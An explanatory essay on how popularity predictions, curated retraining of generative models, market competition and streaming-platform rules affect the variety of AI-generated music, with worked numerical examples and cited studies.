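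One change raised the scores of recent releases just before the page was assembled but did not alter the ranker, and continued training cancelled the boost. Another estimated how much an item's position on the screen had contributed to its clicks and removed that part from the score. This made popular items less dominant and increased the variety of artists, but it did not lead people to music that was new to them, because correcting bias in the data on familiar songs does not create data on unfamiliar ones. Methods that favoured items the model was uncertain about increased listening to new releases the most, but somewhat reduced engagement or diversity.

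### What a good track record shows

In the example with unequal promotion, the predictor forecasts 0.4 and 1.0, which match the outcomes exactly. It is perfect by any ordinary measure, but the works have equal appeal and the platform causes the whole difference in their outcomes. A predictor that correctly estimated both stable parts at 0.2 would score much worse on the same data.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) warn in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that when test data come from a market that one recommender has shaped, the usual way of testing recommenders is biased towards those similar to it. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) adds that this feedback loop makes past rankings appear closer to people's preferences than they were.

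Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs an extreme case. Suppose a song's chance of becoming a hit depends only on the published prediction $p$. That chance is $p + 0.01$ if $p$ is at most 0.5, and $p - 0.01$ if $p$ is higher.

1. No single prediction comes true exactly, because the real chance is always one point away.
2. A predictor that picks at random between 0.5 and a number barely above it is right on average. Hits follow about half the time, and no test that treats nearly equal predictions alike can find a meaningful error.
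3. Its mean squared error is about 0.25, the same as for guessing the result of a coin toss. It explains none of the variation between hits and flops.
4. A predictor that always answers 0 causes hits only 1 per cent of the time, so its error is 0.01. Always answering 1 does equally well.

The first predictor's forecasts keep the odds of a hit even, but an observer would conclude that hits are a matter of luck and that the forecasts accurately reflect this. The predictor that always answers 0 has an error 25 times smaller because it makes nearly every song fail, which doesn't help musicians or listeners. Perdomo constructed this artificial example to prove that such cases can exist. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 60 per cent chance happen 60 per cent of the time. When predictions affect the events, calibration is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is useful.

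Accuracy on existing users may also not extend to new ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that influence both a sample, such as an app's current users, and the wider population. In the worst case, the predictions lead the sample to act as predicted and the population to do the opposite.

Predictions that nobody acted on are much better evidence of a predictor's accuracy. APEX, the predictor for AI-made songs, reached a correlation of only 0.35 with plays, but nobody had used its scores to promote the songs in its test. Its result is therefore better evidence of how well sound can predict plays than a much higher correlation from a predictor that had chosen the playlists, although the two platforms' own promotion still affected the play counts. Once a predictor is in use, its owner can exclude a random sample of songs from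 promotion based on its scores, then check how well the scores match those songs' plays. In the example with equal appeal, two unpromoted works would both get 0.2, which would reveal the predictor's error.

A record company may not care whether its predictor finds songs that would have sold anyway or makes songs sell by getting them promoted. A good track record shows that promoting the chosen songs is profitable, but not that the company chose better songs. In the Music Lab experiment, false download counts came true for most songs, although the person who made them up had no special insight into music.

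### Predictions about works that already exist

These results all concern predictions about given works, but retraining changes how much attention each work gets, which can make consumption more concentrated and less diverse. If the two works in the example stand for two styles and plays follow the predictions, their shares are 29 and 71 per cent, and the effective number of styles heard falls from 2 to 1.8, even though the catalogue has not changed. Better prediction would not remove the effect entirely, because a ranked list turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility even when the scores are perfect (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*).

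Chaney and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated communities of 100 users, where ten new items arrived at each step regardless of what users had chosen before. Repeated retraining made users' choices more alike without making the users better off, and the users who lost the most tended to be the ones whose choices became most like other people's. Chaney and colleagues use "homogenization" to mean this loss of diversity in what people consume. The items themselves did not become more alike.

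Works become more alike only if creators respond to the predictions. De Pasquale and colleagues write that creators shift towards formats known to get high engagement. This is plausible, but they state it as background and do not measure it.

A generator can shift toward a popular style without anyone deciding to copy a hit. Suppose it makes two styles equally often, and a developer tunes it to the platform's predictions of 0.4 and 1.0 with a KL penalty of strength 0.25. The favoured style then grows to 92 per cent of the output. If the developer used the stable parts as the reward instead, both styles would score 0.2 and the generator would keep making them equally often.

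## Retraining a generative model on the works audiences chose

A developer can produce the same kind of shift without a popularity score. In curated retraining, each new generator trains on the outputs people selected from the previous one. Some of this already happens unplanned. The image generator Midjourney returns four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public image collection, includes only the enlarged pictures, so a generator that trains on it learns from the choices of Midjourney's users.

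Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when this cycle repeats. Each round of their model has three steps:

1. The generator makes $K$ candidates.
2. A person picks one. The chance of picking candidate $x_k$ is $e^{r(x_k)} / \sum_j e^{r(x_j)}$, where the reward $r$ measures how much people like a work.
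3. The next generator trains on the picks alone and reproduces their mixture exactly.

People in this model usually pick a work they like more. The new generator has no access to the rewards or the rejected candidates.

### Why the reward rises and its variance vanishes

Let $r_*$ be the highest reward among the works that the first generator can make. Ferbach and colleagues proved that each round raises the average of $e^r$ by at least

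$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

The more the works differ in appeal, the faster the average rises. But the average can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the gains must shrink to zero, which requires the variance to shrink to zero too. The process here ends when only the best-liked works are left, whereas in Hardt's model a retrained predictor could settle on the stable signal with good and bad works both still in the catalogue.

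The surviving works can still differ from one another when the variance in reward reaches zero. In the limit, the generator makes only top-scoring works, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. If a thousand dissimilar songs tied for first place, all thousand would survive. Exact ties are unlikely, though, and the effect of any small difference in appeal grows with each round. The loop also cannot produce anything better than the first generator could make, because choosing and copying create no new works.

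With very many candidates, each round of retraining multiplies each work's probability by $e^r$ and rescales, so $t$ rounds have the same effect as tuning with a KL penalty at $\beta = 1/t$. In the earlier four-style example, ten rounds would leave 1.1 effective styles, as tuning at $\beta = 0.1$ did. A developer who tunes a model chooses $\beta$, but in curated retraining the equivalent $\beta$ falls with each round.

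### Two styles

Suppose a generator makes styles A and B equally often, people choose between two candidates, and A wins 60 per cent of the contests between the two styles. If A has share $a$, both candidates are A with probability $a^2$, and there is one of each with probability $2a(1-a)$. A's share in the next round is therefore

$$a' = a^2 + 0.6\times 2a(1-a) = 1.2a - 0.2a^2$$

Style A's share rises from 50 to 55 per cent in the first round and to 60 per cent in the second. After ten rounds it is 89 per cent, and the effective number of styles has fallen from 2 to 1.4. If audiences chose from very many candidates each time, A's share would be 98 per cent after ten rounds.

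The result changes if part of each round's training data is reference data, such as new human-made songs, split evenly between the styles:

| Rounds | A's share, picks only | A's share, 10% reference data | A's share, 50% reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 74% | 68% | 55% |
| 10 | 89% | 75% | 55% |
| 20 | 99% | 79% | 55% |
| Limit | 100% | 79% | 55% |

When half the training data is fresh reference data, split evenly between A and B, A's share stops at 55 per cent. This is because people's picks from a generator that produces 55 per cent A are 60 per cent A, and averaging those picks with the evenly split half gives 55 per cent again. With only 1 per cent reference data, B still does not disappear, but A ends up with about 97.5 per cent.

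Ferbach and colleagues proved two results about such mixtures. The average reward stays above its starting value, and the generator stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if the curated share is below $1/K$, which is a quarter of the data when people choose among four pictures. This condition is cautious, since the half-and-half example is exactly at the limit and still causes no problems.

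They also tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. A classifier, a program that recognises the class of an image, replaced the human judges. In each round the generator made 50,000 images and the simulated judges kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that an image showed a plane, the generator made almost only planes after ten rounds.

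A second test bears more directly on the worry about popularity scores. It rewarded images by how confident the classifier was about any class, so the reward was not designed to favour planes over cats. The classes' shares of the generated images still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier is surer about some kinds of picture than others. A score that favours clean production could shift a music generator between genres in the same way. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a while and then levelled off.

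### When taste follows the output

Ferbach and colleagues assume that people's tastes never change, whereas Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let taste drift towards whatever the generator makes. They describe each work by a list of features, such as tone or colour, and taste as a direction in the space of those features. People are more likely to pick works whose features point in the same direction as their taste. After each round, taste moves a small part of the way towards the average features of the new output.

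If the generator trains only on the works people pick, it can end up making a single work, which people then like best. Any work can be that one, depending on the starting point. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in, and they proved that a work will take over if it already makes up more than three quarters of the output and people's taste is already close to it. Smaller leads may also lock in, but the theorem does not cover them. It also does not cover a work that has a twin with the same features, since output can shift from one to the other without changing anyone's taste. In music, a style might therefore lock in even if no one song did.

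In an image experiment by Wei and colleagues, the simulated users began with a taste for airplanes, and the airplane share rose from about 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When the users began with a taste for cats, cats took over instead. But taste moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the output in each round, so more than four fifths of the original taste remained at the end, and the results were mostly what a fixed taste would produce. The lock-in also remained when the researchers tried other speeds of drift.

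They proved that with enough reference data, the system has only one stable outcome, a mixture it reaches from any starting point. When 90 per cent of each round's data came from the original photographs, the ten classes stayed close to equal whether the users had begun by liking airplanes or cats. The formula for the guarantee never allows the curated share to exceed one sixth, and at the sharpness of choice in the experiment it requires a share below about one in ten billion. The experiment was stable with a share of one in ten, so the formula is a poor guide to how much reference data a real system needs.

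Wei and colleagues ran the same kind of tests on text, using the older language model GPT-2 and news articles on four subjects, and report that the results also fit the theory.

Reference data costs money, and rare kinds cost more. They therefore looked for the cheapest mixture that would keep four expensive classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) at 8 per cent of the output or more:

| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Smallest share among the four classes |
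|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even mixture | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Mixture chosen by their method | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The method met the target and cost about a third less than the larger even mixture. It saves money by putting all the reference data into a few classes, here at most five of the ten. A platform using it for music would have to decide in advance which styles to keep, and some of the others would get no fresh examples.

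### Several generators at once

Companies also train their models on one another's output, either on purpose or because it is common on the web. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, modelled two generators that each learn from real data, their own outputs and the other's outputs, including outputs that people selected. If both use enough real data, the pair settles into a single stable state.

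When there is only one generator, more human selection brings its output closer to what people want. Zhang and colleagues showed that this can fail when two generators influence each other. In their worked example, people's choices push a text model up by one unit on a quality they care about and down by one unit on a quality they don't. The text model's captions then shape an image model, whose pictures shape the next captions. Once the effects have gone round this loop, the downward push on the second quality lowers the first by 1.5 units, so the first ends up at $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$.

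The example is less alarming than it looks, because its numbers break the condition for stability. Repeated retraining would move the two models away from that state, and their distance from it in one direction would grow about 1.6 times with each round. A simulation with 24 features is better evidence. When the two models influenced each other weakly, more curated data for one of them improved both. When the influence was strong, it improved that model but made the other worse. Zhang and colleagues also paired image generators whose simulated users preferred warm and cool colours, and two small language models with different tasks, and report that more curation did not always help in those tests either.

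These results all concern how well the output suits people, not how varied it is. Variety depends on whether the generators' audiences have similar tastes. If they do, training on a rival's selected output narrows a generator just as training on its own would, but if they don't, the rival's output works somewhat like reference data.

### DarwinTunes

The experiments described so far used formulas or classifiers in place of an audience. DarwinTunes, a website run by scientists at Imperial College London, had real listeners. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) describes how 6,931 people rated loops of sound over 2,513 generations. A program bred the loops as if they were organisms, without using a generative model.

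The program started with two random loops and bred their descendants for 100 generations without selection, producing a varied population of 100 loops, each eight seconds long. Visitors then rated loops from "I can't stand it" to "I love it" without seeing anyone else's ratings. According to New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct*, each time visitors had rated 20 loops, the program paired the ten best and bred four offspring from each pair. The offspring combined random parts of both parents, with some mutations, and replaced all 20 loops.

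The researchers later asked people to rate a random sample of 2,000 loops from across the generations. Average appeal rose quickly for 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off. Chord clarity and rhythmic complexity, as measured by software, also rose over that period and then levelled off. Populations bred without ratings had much less of both by generation 100, so the improvement came from the listeners' choices.

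The loops plateaued before reaching the combination of chords and rhythm that the researchers estimated would please listeners most, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*. MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into the part due to selection and the part due to imperfect copying. They attributed most of the plateau to copying. Listeners kept choosing better loops, but as the loops became more complex, random mixing more often broke up a tune and bass line that worked well together. MacCallum told New Atlas that a loop might inherit two bass lines or two tunes.

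In Ferbach's model, the gains end when the surviving works are all equally good, but in DarwinTunes they ended while there were still better loops to find, and mixing and mutation kept adding variety. A process that copies badly can therefore stay varied, but with lower quality. A modern generator copies patterns far more faithfully than random splicing does, so it would probably get closer to what listeners like best and lose more variety in doing so.

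Direct evidence about variety is more limited. The loops moved as a group towards clear chords and busy rhythms, and Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, said they sounded like electronic dance music. He suspected that this reflected the kind of people who visited the site. In *μTunes*, a similar experiment with single-line melodies, listeners' votes made the tunes simpler and more consonant but more varied in rhythm. The tunes also showed slight signs of splitting into genres, which selection by one shared taste would not produce.

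### Dropping the assumptions

The prediction that one kind of work will take over depends on people sharing the same tastes and not getting bored, and on new human work being scarce.

A shared taste may accurately describe the people who choose the works even when it describes the public poorly. Ferbach and colleagues mention that the people who rated the images in one well-known collection came mostly from rich Western countries, and they think the same is probably true of JourneyDB. But *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that two groups with different favourites can keep both in the output, without any reference data. In its model, each choice follows one group's taste or the other's at random. When the two tastes barely overlap, each favourite's share of the output approaches the relative size of the group that likes it. Anything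 neither group especially likes still disappears.

Their proof assumes many candidates per choice, and the two-style example has a different outcome with only two. Suppose 60 per cent of listeners prefer style A, 40 per cent prefer B, and each group picks its own style in 80 per cent of contests between the two. A then wins $0.6\times0.8 + 0.4\times0.2 = 56$ per cent of these contests. With two candidates per choice, only this average matters, so A takes over completely, just as it would if all listeners shared one taste. With very many candidates, A settles at two thirds of the output. The larger group then picks A about 89 per cent of the time and the smaller group about 33 per cent, which keeps A's share at $0.6\times0.89 + 0.4\times0.33$, or about two thirds. The minority keeps its style because its members can nearly always find an example of it among many candidates, whereas with two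 they often have to choose between two songs in style A.

With many candidates, a minority style survives only if the odds by which its listeners prefer it (here 4 to 1) exceed the ratio of the larger group to the smaller (here 1.5 to 1). Listeners who only slightly prefer a minority style would lose it. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds that reference data still has a stabilizing effect when people's tastes differ and their choices include random noise.

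Suppose audiences get bored with style A as it spreads, so that its winning rate drops by four points for every ten points its share rises above half. If A wins 60 per cent of contests at an even split, it wins only 50 per cent once it has three quarters of the output, and its share stops growing there. People then like the two styles equally, so the variance of the reward has vanished, as Ferbach and colleagues predict, but both styles are still present. The reward is also no longer guaranteed to rise, because A loses appeal as it spreads. Wei assumes the opposite of boredom, and the evidence for this comes largely from people who write with AI help, whose style and opinions shift towards the software's. It doesn't establish whether listeners' tastes in songs shift the same way.

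New human work prevents a complete takeover, but only if it stays different from the generator's output. If half of each round's data comes from musicians who copy the current mixture of styles, A still takes over, but it takes about 21 rounds instead of ten to reach 89 per cent. Not all musicians copy like that. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* cites a comment on DarwinTunes that real music changes more through deliberate reworking than through random mutation. Old data can also prevent a takeover. Ferbach's stability result holds when the reference data are samples saved from the first generator, but a loop with no other outside source would never make anything the first generator could not.

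## Competition, the taste for novelty and platform rules

New human work can keep a retraining loop varied only if some musicians have a reason to make something other than the current hit. The reason may be financial, since a style that few people make can have listeners whom nobody serves. But musicians can also have a financial reason to copy what is already popular, because it usually has the biggest audience. Economists have argued for almost a century about which incentive is stronger.

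### Two sellers on one street

*Stability in Competition* (1929), by the American statistician and economist Harold Hotelling, describes a street where buyers are spread evenly and each buys from the nearer of two sellers. Suppose the street runs from 0 to 100, with seller A at 30 and seller B at 70. The boundary between their customers is at 50, so each gets half. If A moves to 60, the boundary moves to 65 and A gets 65 per cent of the buyers. B then has a reason to move to the other side of A, and the moves stop only when both sellers are at 50, where neither can gain by moving.

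Buyers are worse off when both sellers are in the middle of the street. Their average walk is 25 with both sellers at 50, but would be 12.5 with sellers at 25 and 75. Each seller gets half the trade either way. Hotelling meant the street to represent any quality on which products differ, such as the sweetness of cider, and he thought buyers faced "an excessive sameness" everywhere.

Hotelling's sellers also set prices, and that part of his argument turned out to be wrong. Claude d'Aspremont, Jean Jaskold Gabszewicz and Jacques-François Thisse showed in 1979 that sellers close together keep undercutting each other. Under a different assumption about the cost of travel, two sellers move to opposite ends of the street. Streaming subscribers pay the same whichever song they play, so price competition doesn't push musicians on these services to differ from one another.

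The number of sellers matters too. Three sellers never reach stable positions, because if all three stand at 50 and each gets a third of the buyers, any of them can get nearly half by moving slightly to one side. Four sellers can reach stable positions, with two at 25 and two at 75. A street with thousands of sellers would have one near every buyer. Popular music has thousands of producers, so crowding in the middle should be mild, unless most of them depend on the same few generators.

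### Sharing a hit

In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) studies producers who compete using generative AI. Works come in types, some types are worth more than others, and a producer gains less from a type when rivals make it too. Raghavan found that at equilibrium, where no producer can gain by changing strategy alone, the producers make less varied work than would be best for everyone. Adding competitors makes the work more varied.

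A small example has both effects. Of 100 listeners, 60 want style A and 40 want style B, and producers of the same style share its listeners equally. Two producers choose without seeing each other's choice. If the rival picks A with probability $p$, a song in style A can expect $60(1-p/2)$ listeners and a song in style B can expect $20+20p$. The two are equal when $p$ is 0.8, and then either style brings 36 listeners on average. Both producers pick A 64 per cent of the time, which leaves the 40 fans of B with nothing. Repeating the calculation for other numbers of producers gives:

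| Producers | Chance that each picks A | Chance that would serve most listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 68% | 55% |
| 10 | 60% | 51% |

The last column approaches one half because, in this example, one song is enough to serve all the fans of a style, so each style needs only one producer. Producers care about how many listeners they get, and with ten producers, the share making each style almost exactly matches the share of listeners who prefer it.

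Some of the loss occurs because producers choose without knowing each other's plans. If they knew, one would choose A and get 60 listeners, and the other would choose B and get 40, since switching to A would get the second producer only 30. Someone uploading to a platform that receives tens of thousands of new songs a day knows little about what other producers are planning.

Raghavan tested the idea with language models playing Scattergories, a word game that awards points for valid answers that no other player gave. A model that did well alone could do badly against rivals, and vice versa. A popularity score likewise rates each work in isolation.

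### Picking from the same few models

Many companies that offer generative tools use models built by others. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, analyse platforms that each pick one model from a shared pool. Users are divided into types, and a model's score for a type is the average appeal of its output to those users. Every user goes to the platform whose model scores highest for them, and platforms that tie split the users. A platform's payoff is the share of all users it attracts, weighted by its model's scores for them.

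One of their examples has two equally large groups of users and two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for group A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Score for group B | 0.35 | 0.80 |

If the first platform runs model 1 and the second runs model 2, the first attracts group A and earns $0.5\times0.90=0.45$, and the second attracts group B and earns $0.5\times0.80=0.40$. This arrangement is stable because either platform would earn less by switching to the other's model and splitting both groups with it. The first would earn 0.41 with model 2, and the second would earn 0.31 with model 1. Model 1 stays in use despite its much lower average because it is the best available for one large group.

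A better pool of models can undo this. Wei and colleagues give a case in which a new model lowers the average score that users receive from 0.85 to 0.84. A third model that scores 0.91 for group A and 0.77 for group B would have that effect:

1. The first platform switches from model 1 to model 3, since 0.455 is more than 0.45.
2. The second platform still earns 0.40 from group B. If it also takes model 3, it gets half of everybody, which is worth 0.42, so it switches.
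3. Neither goes back. Model 1 would now attract nobody, and model 2 would bring 0.40.

Group A has gained 0.01 and group B has lost 0.03. Each platform acted sensibly, and the two ended up identical.

Wei and colleagues also proved that all platforms can settle on one model when a single group is large enough. If $\rho$ is the model's lead with that group and $\Gamma$ is the largest gap between it and any other model elsewhere, the group's share has to be at least

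$$1-\frac{1}{1+2\Gamma/\rho}$$

With a lead of 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, the group needs to be 80 per cent of users. With a gap of 0.05, half is enough. In other cases the platforms keep switching indefinitely in response to one another.

The model fits people who make songs and are choosing a tool better than it fits listeners. Someone who makes songs may well use one tool for everything, but a listener with one subscription can hear music from every generator and from human musicians.

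### A generator that costs nothing to run

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, looks at individual creators. The creators' tastes have the same distribution as the audience's. Each creator can make one work by hand in their own style at a cost $c$, take one at random from a generator for free, or make nothing. The platform keeps a share $\gamma$ of revenue, and a work in style $x$ earns its creator

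$$(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of the audience that wants the style, $q(x)$ is its share of the catalogue, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly crowding counts. Works in neglected styles therefore earn more.

Suppose 80 per cent of listeners want pop and 20 per cent want jazz, while the generator makes 90 per cent pop and 10 per cent jazz. Let $\gamma$ be 0.3, $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $c$ be 0.1. If the catalogue matched the listeners, every work would earn 0.7. After costs, a creator would keep 0.6 from a hand-made work and 0.7 from a generated one, so everyone would use the generator and the catalogue would become 90 per cent pop. A matching catalogue can therefore last only if the generator's mixture also matches the audience. Chaimanowong concludes that free generative AI always distorts the mix of content unless the model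 is perfectly trained.

Competition removes part of the distortion. When pop makes up 90 per cent of the catalogue, a jazz work earns 0.99, so a jazz musician working by hand earns 0.89 after costs, compared with an average of 0.69 using the generator. Some go back to working by hand until the two options pay the same. By then, jazz makes up 15.6 per cent of the catalogue, and about three in ten jazz musicians work by hand.

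Replacing the generator with a much narrower one, which makes 98 per cent pop, hardly changes the result. Jazz ends up at 15.9 per cent, because about seven in ten jazz musicians now find it worth working by hand. In this model, raising the cost of working by hand reduces variety far more than tuning the generator hard to popularity. At $c=0.2$ with the original generator, jazz falls to about 12 per cent.

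The lemma depends on Chaimanowong's assumption that creators put no real effort into customizing the generator's output, but anyone can type "jazz" into Suno. If requests took no effort and worked perfectly, people would request jazz until it paid no more than pop, and the catalogue would match the audience again. In the model, every work in a style also has an equal chance of being liked. This leaves out early luck and promotion, which could easily keep a new jazz song from earning the premium that the formula predicts.

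### Chart songs and their neighbours

The models so far assume that listeners want particular styles and don't mind if songs within a style sound alike. If people also tire of similar songs, producers have another reason to make songs that differ from one another's.

In *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?* (2017), Noah Askin and Michael Mauskapf examined how a song's similarity to its rivals affected its chart success, using nearly 27,000 songs that had appeared on the Billboard Hot 100 since 1958. They used software measures of features such as tempo, energy and danceability to calculate how similar each song was to other recent chart songs. Songs that sounded very much like their rivals were less likely to reach the top. Slightly different songs did best, and very different ones did worse. This pattern held after accounting for genre, the artist's earlier success and the record label.

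All of the songs had already charted, so the result concerns what separates big hits from small ones and may not apply to the many more releases that never chart. It is also a correlation, which could arise because established stars have more freedom to depart from the current sound. Adjusting for past success only partly removes that explanation.

In *Are Atypical Things More Popular?* (2018), Jonah Berger and Grant Packard similarly found that songs whose lyrics covered topics less typical of their genre ranked higher on download charts. This supports the general idea with a different measure and a different set of songs, but it too starts from songs that had sold well. A more direct test would be a Music Lab-style experiment that places the same song among similar songs in one world and dissimilar songs in another.

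If the pattern is real, it limits homogenization without producing much variety. A producer who aims to differ slightly from the chart still stays close to it. When many producers differ in the same direction, the whole chart shifts. Listeners may experience this as fashion, but the songs in any given month can still be similar.

### Whether a score can learn to be different

A popularity predictor such as APEX has no information about what else is on the market, so it cannot reward a song for being slightly unlike the current chart. It can only learn which sounds did well during the period its training data cover.

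Suppose songs differ on a single scale from 0 to 100, the chart averages 50, and songs 5 points from the average do best. A predictor trained on that chart gives top scores to 45 and 55. If developers then fill the chart with songs at 55, the average moves there and the best positions become 50 and 60. The predictor still gives 55 a top score, although it is now the average. Retraining corrects this, but only after people have played the new songs, and by then the chart may have moved again. This may be one reason why the predictors of British chart success did as well with one year of data as with three decades.

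Developers could also give the predictor the distance between a song and the current chart, which is roughly what Askin and Mauskapf measured. The rule would then carry over from one year to the next. But this distance would not account for the songs that rivals are about to release, and developers using the same score would all aim for the same gap in the market. The producers in Raghavan's model avoid this only because each chooses at random.

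Plays per song contain some information about crowding. In the earlier audience, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent want each of four styles. If the catalogue holds those styles in shares of 70, 20, 7 and 3 per cent, Chaimanowong's formula with $\alpha=0.5$ and no commission gives earnings per song of 0.76, 1.22, 1.69 and 1.83. A predictor trained on those figures would score the rarest style highest, and tuning a generator to it would widen the catalogue. Once the catalogue matched the audience, every style would earn 1 and the score would favour none of them.

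A developer would have to tune gently and retrain often to get that result, because a generator tuned hard to these scores would overproduce the fourth style. Nobody seems to have checked how much of this signal remains in real play counts. Promotion and cumulative advantage also raise plays for styles that are already common, and may well outweigh the effect of scarcity.

### How much AI music people hear

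Most of these arguments assume that AI-made songs reach an audience. According to the streaming services' own figures, people upload enormous numbers of them but play very few.

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the French service received about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all new uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning generated with bots or similar methods to collect royalties, compared with 8 per cent across the whole catalogue. If 85 per cent are also fraudulent in 2026, genuine listening to these tracks makes up less than half a per cent of Deezer's streams.

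Apple's figures are close to that. According to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*, Apple Music vice president Oliver Schusser said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were entirely AI-made and that they received less than 0.5 per cent of listening. Barmack reported much the same in August in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*. Giella (2026) reports in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* that Robert Andersen, who runs music at Tidal, wrote in November that 96 per cent of AI-generated songs got no plays.

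These numbers are weak evidence that listeners reject AI music. New uploads of any kind compete with decades of older recordings, so half of one month's uploads would get far less than half of the listening even if people liked them as much as everything else. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, and says this is why they get so few streams. Comparing AI tracks with human-made songs by unknown artists, uploaded in the same week and recommended equally often, would be more informative, but the services have not published such a comparison.

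The small share means that the public's response to AI music is a minor part of the play data from which a predictor would learn. If a few songs get nearly all the plays of AI music, as the Tidal figure suggests, those few could influence the next generators, while the other 96 per cent would not show up in the play counts.

### What the platforms' rules change

Since the start of 2025, Deezer has used software to detect fully AI-generated tracks and has removed them from its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. In July 2026 it said it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months.

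Spotify announced a narrower rule in August 2026. From mid-September, an "AI Persona" badge marks artist profiles whose identity appears to be AI-generated, and Spotify leaves those artists out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default. Listeners who follow one can still get its songs. Artists can declare themselves as AI personas, and Spotify's staff also review profiles, starting with those that have larger audiences. Spotify says the badge does not describe how the music was made, so a real person who releases fully AI-generated songs under their own name can still appear in recommendations.

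Other services label AI music, restrict payments for it or reject it. Apple now requires its suppliers to declare any material use of AI, and listeners see a "Made With AI" label, according to MacRumors' *Apple Music to Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026). 9to5Mac notes that Apple has not banned such music. YouTube has stopped paying subscription royalties for fully AI-made tracks, as Diab (2026) explains in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*. These tracks keep their advertising revenue, however, as Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube says AI music was 'pulling money away from human artists'*. Tidal said it would reject and remove wholly AI-generated tracks from 9 December 2026, while still accepting music made with some help from AI.

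Each rule affects a different part of the loop:

| Rule | Part of the loop it weakens |
|---|---|
| Deezer leaves detected AI tracks out of recommendations | The growth of early success, for those tracks |
| Deezer deletes fraudulent and unplayed AI tracks | Retraining, because fewer such tracks remain to collect |
| Spotify leaves AI Personas out of recommendations | The growth of early success, for artists with invented identities |
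| Apple labels AI-made tracks | None directly, but anyone training a model can filter by the label |
| YouTube withholds subscription royalties | Tuning, because a high score earns less money |
| Tidal rejects AI-made tracks | The growth of early success and retraining, within Tidal |

None of these rules stops a developer from predicting popularity or tuning a generator to the prediction. The same loop also continues for human musicians, because the services still rank their songs by behaviour such as plays and skips. The artificial markets with different ranking rules indicated that placement can decide which songs stay on top, so keeping AI songs out of recommendations is probably the strongest measure short of removal.

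### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Ben Geudens, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Music platforms are betting on human slop* (2026) that excluding AI artists "protects a production class instead of listener taste". He thinks labels would deal with deception and fraud controls with bots, while an algorithm that responds to skipping would demote bad songs, whoever made them.

He cites a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned in 2025, in which 97 per cent could not tell two AI songs and one human song apart. If participants judged each song separately, about 12.5 per cent would have got all three right by guessing. Only 3 per cent did, which suggests that people tended to take the AI songs for human ones. The result is little evidence of whether they liked the songs. In the same survey, 80 per cent wanted clear labels, which supports Geudens's preferred remedy at least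 as much as exclusion.

Record companies have an interest in the outcome. Tate (2026), in *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*, reports that they want charts around the world to bar AI-generated songs. But Spotify says most of the artists it has verified as real people are independent, so its rule protects obscure human musicians as well as famous ones. The obscure musicians still have to compete with the stars for recommendations.

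Geudens's argument about variety is stronger. A rule that excludes works by their origin does not depend on how similar they are. Under Deezer's policy, an AI song gets no recommendations even if it is unlike anything else in the catalogue, while a human copy of last month's number one can get plenty. To protect variety, a service could limit how many near-identical songs it recommends, whoever made them. Relying on skips and saves, as Geudens proposes, would let in unusual AI songs but would also continue the loop by rewarding generators tuned to produce songs that people don't skip.

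### Tracks without labels

All of these rules except Spotify's staff review depend heavily on detection software or on uploaders telling the truth. Houghton (2026), in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*, describes an internal report from one of the three major record companies. *The Guardian* obtained the report and followed up with its own investigation in December 2026. AI-generated tracks with millions of plays were streaming without a label on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. The same release was sometimes labeled on one service but not on another. Lee (2026), in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, names Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue among the artists affected.

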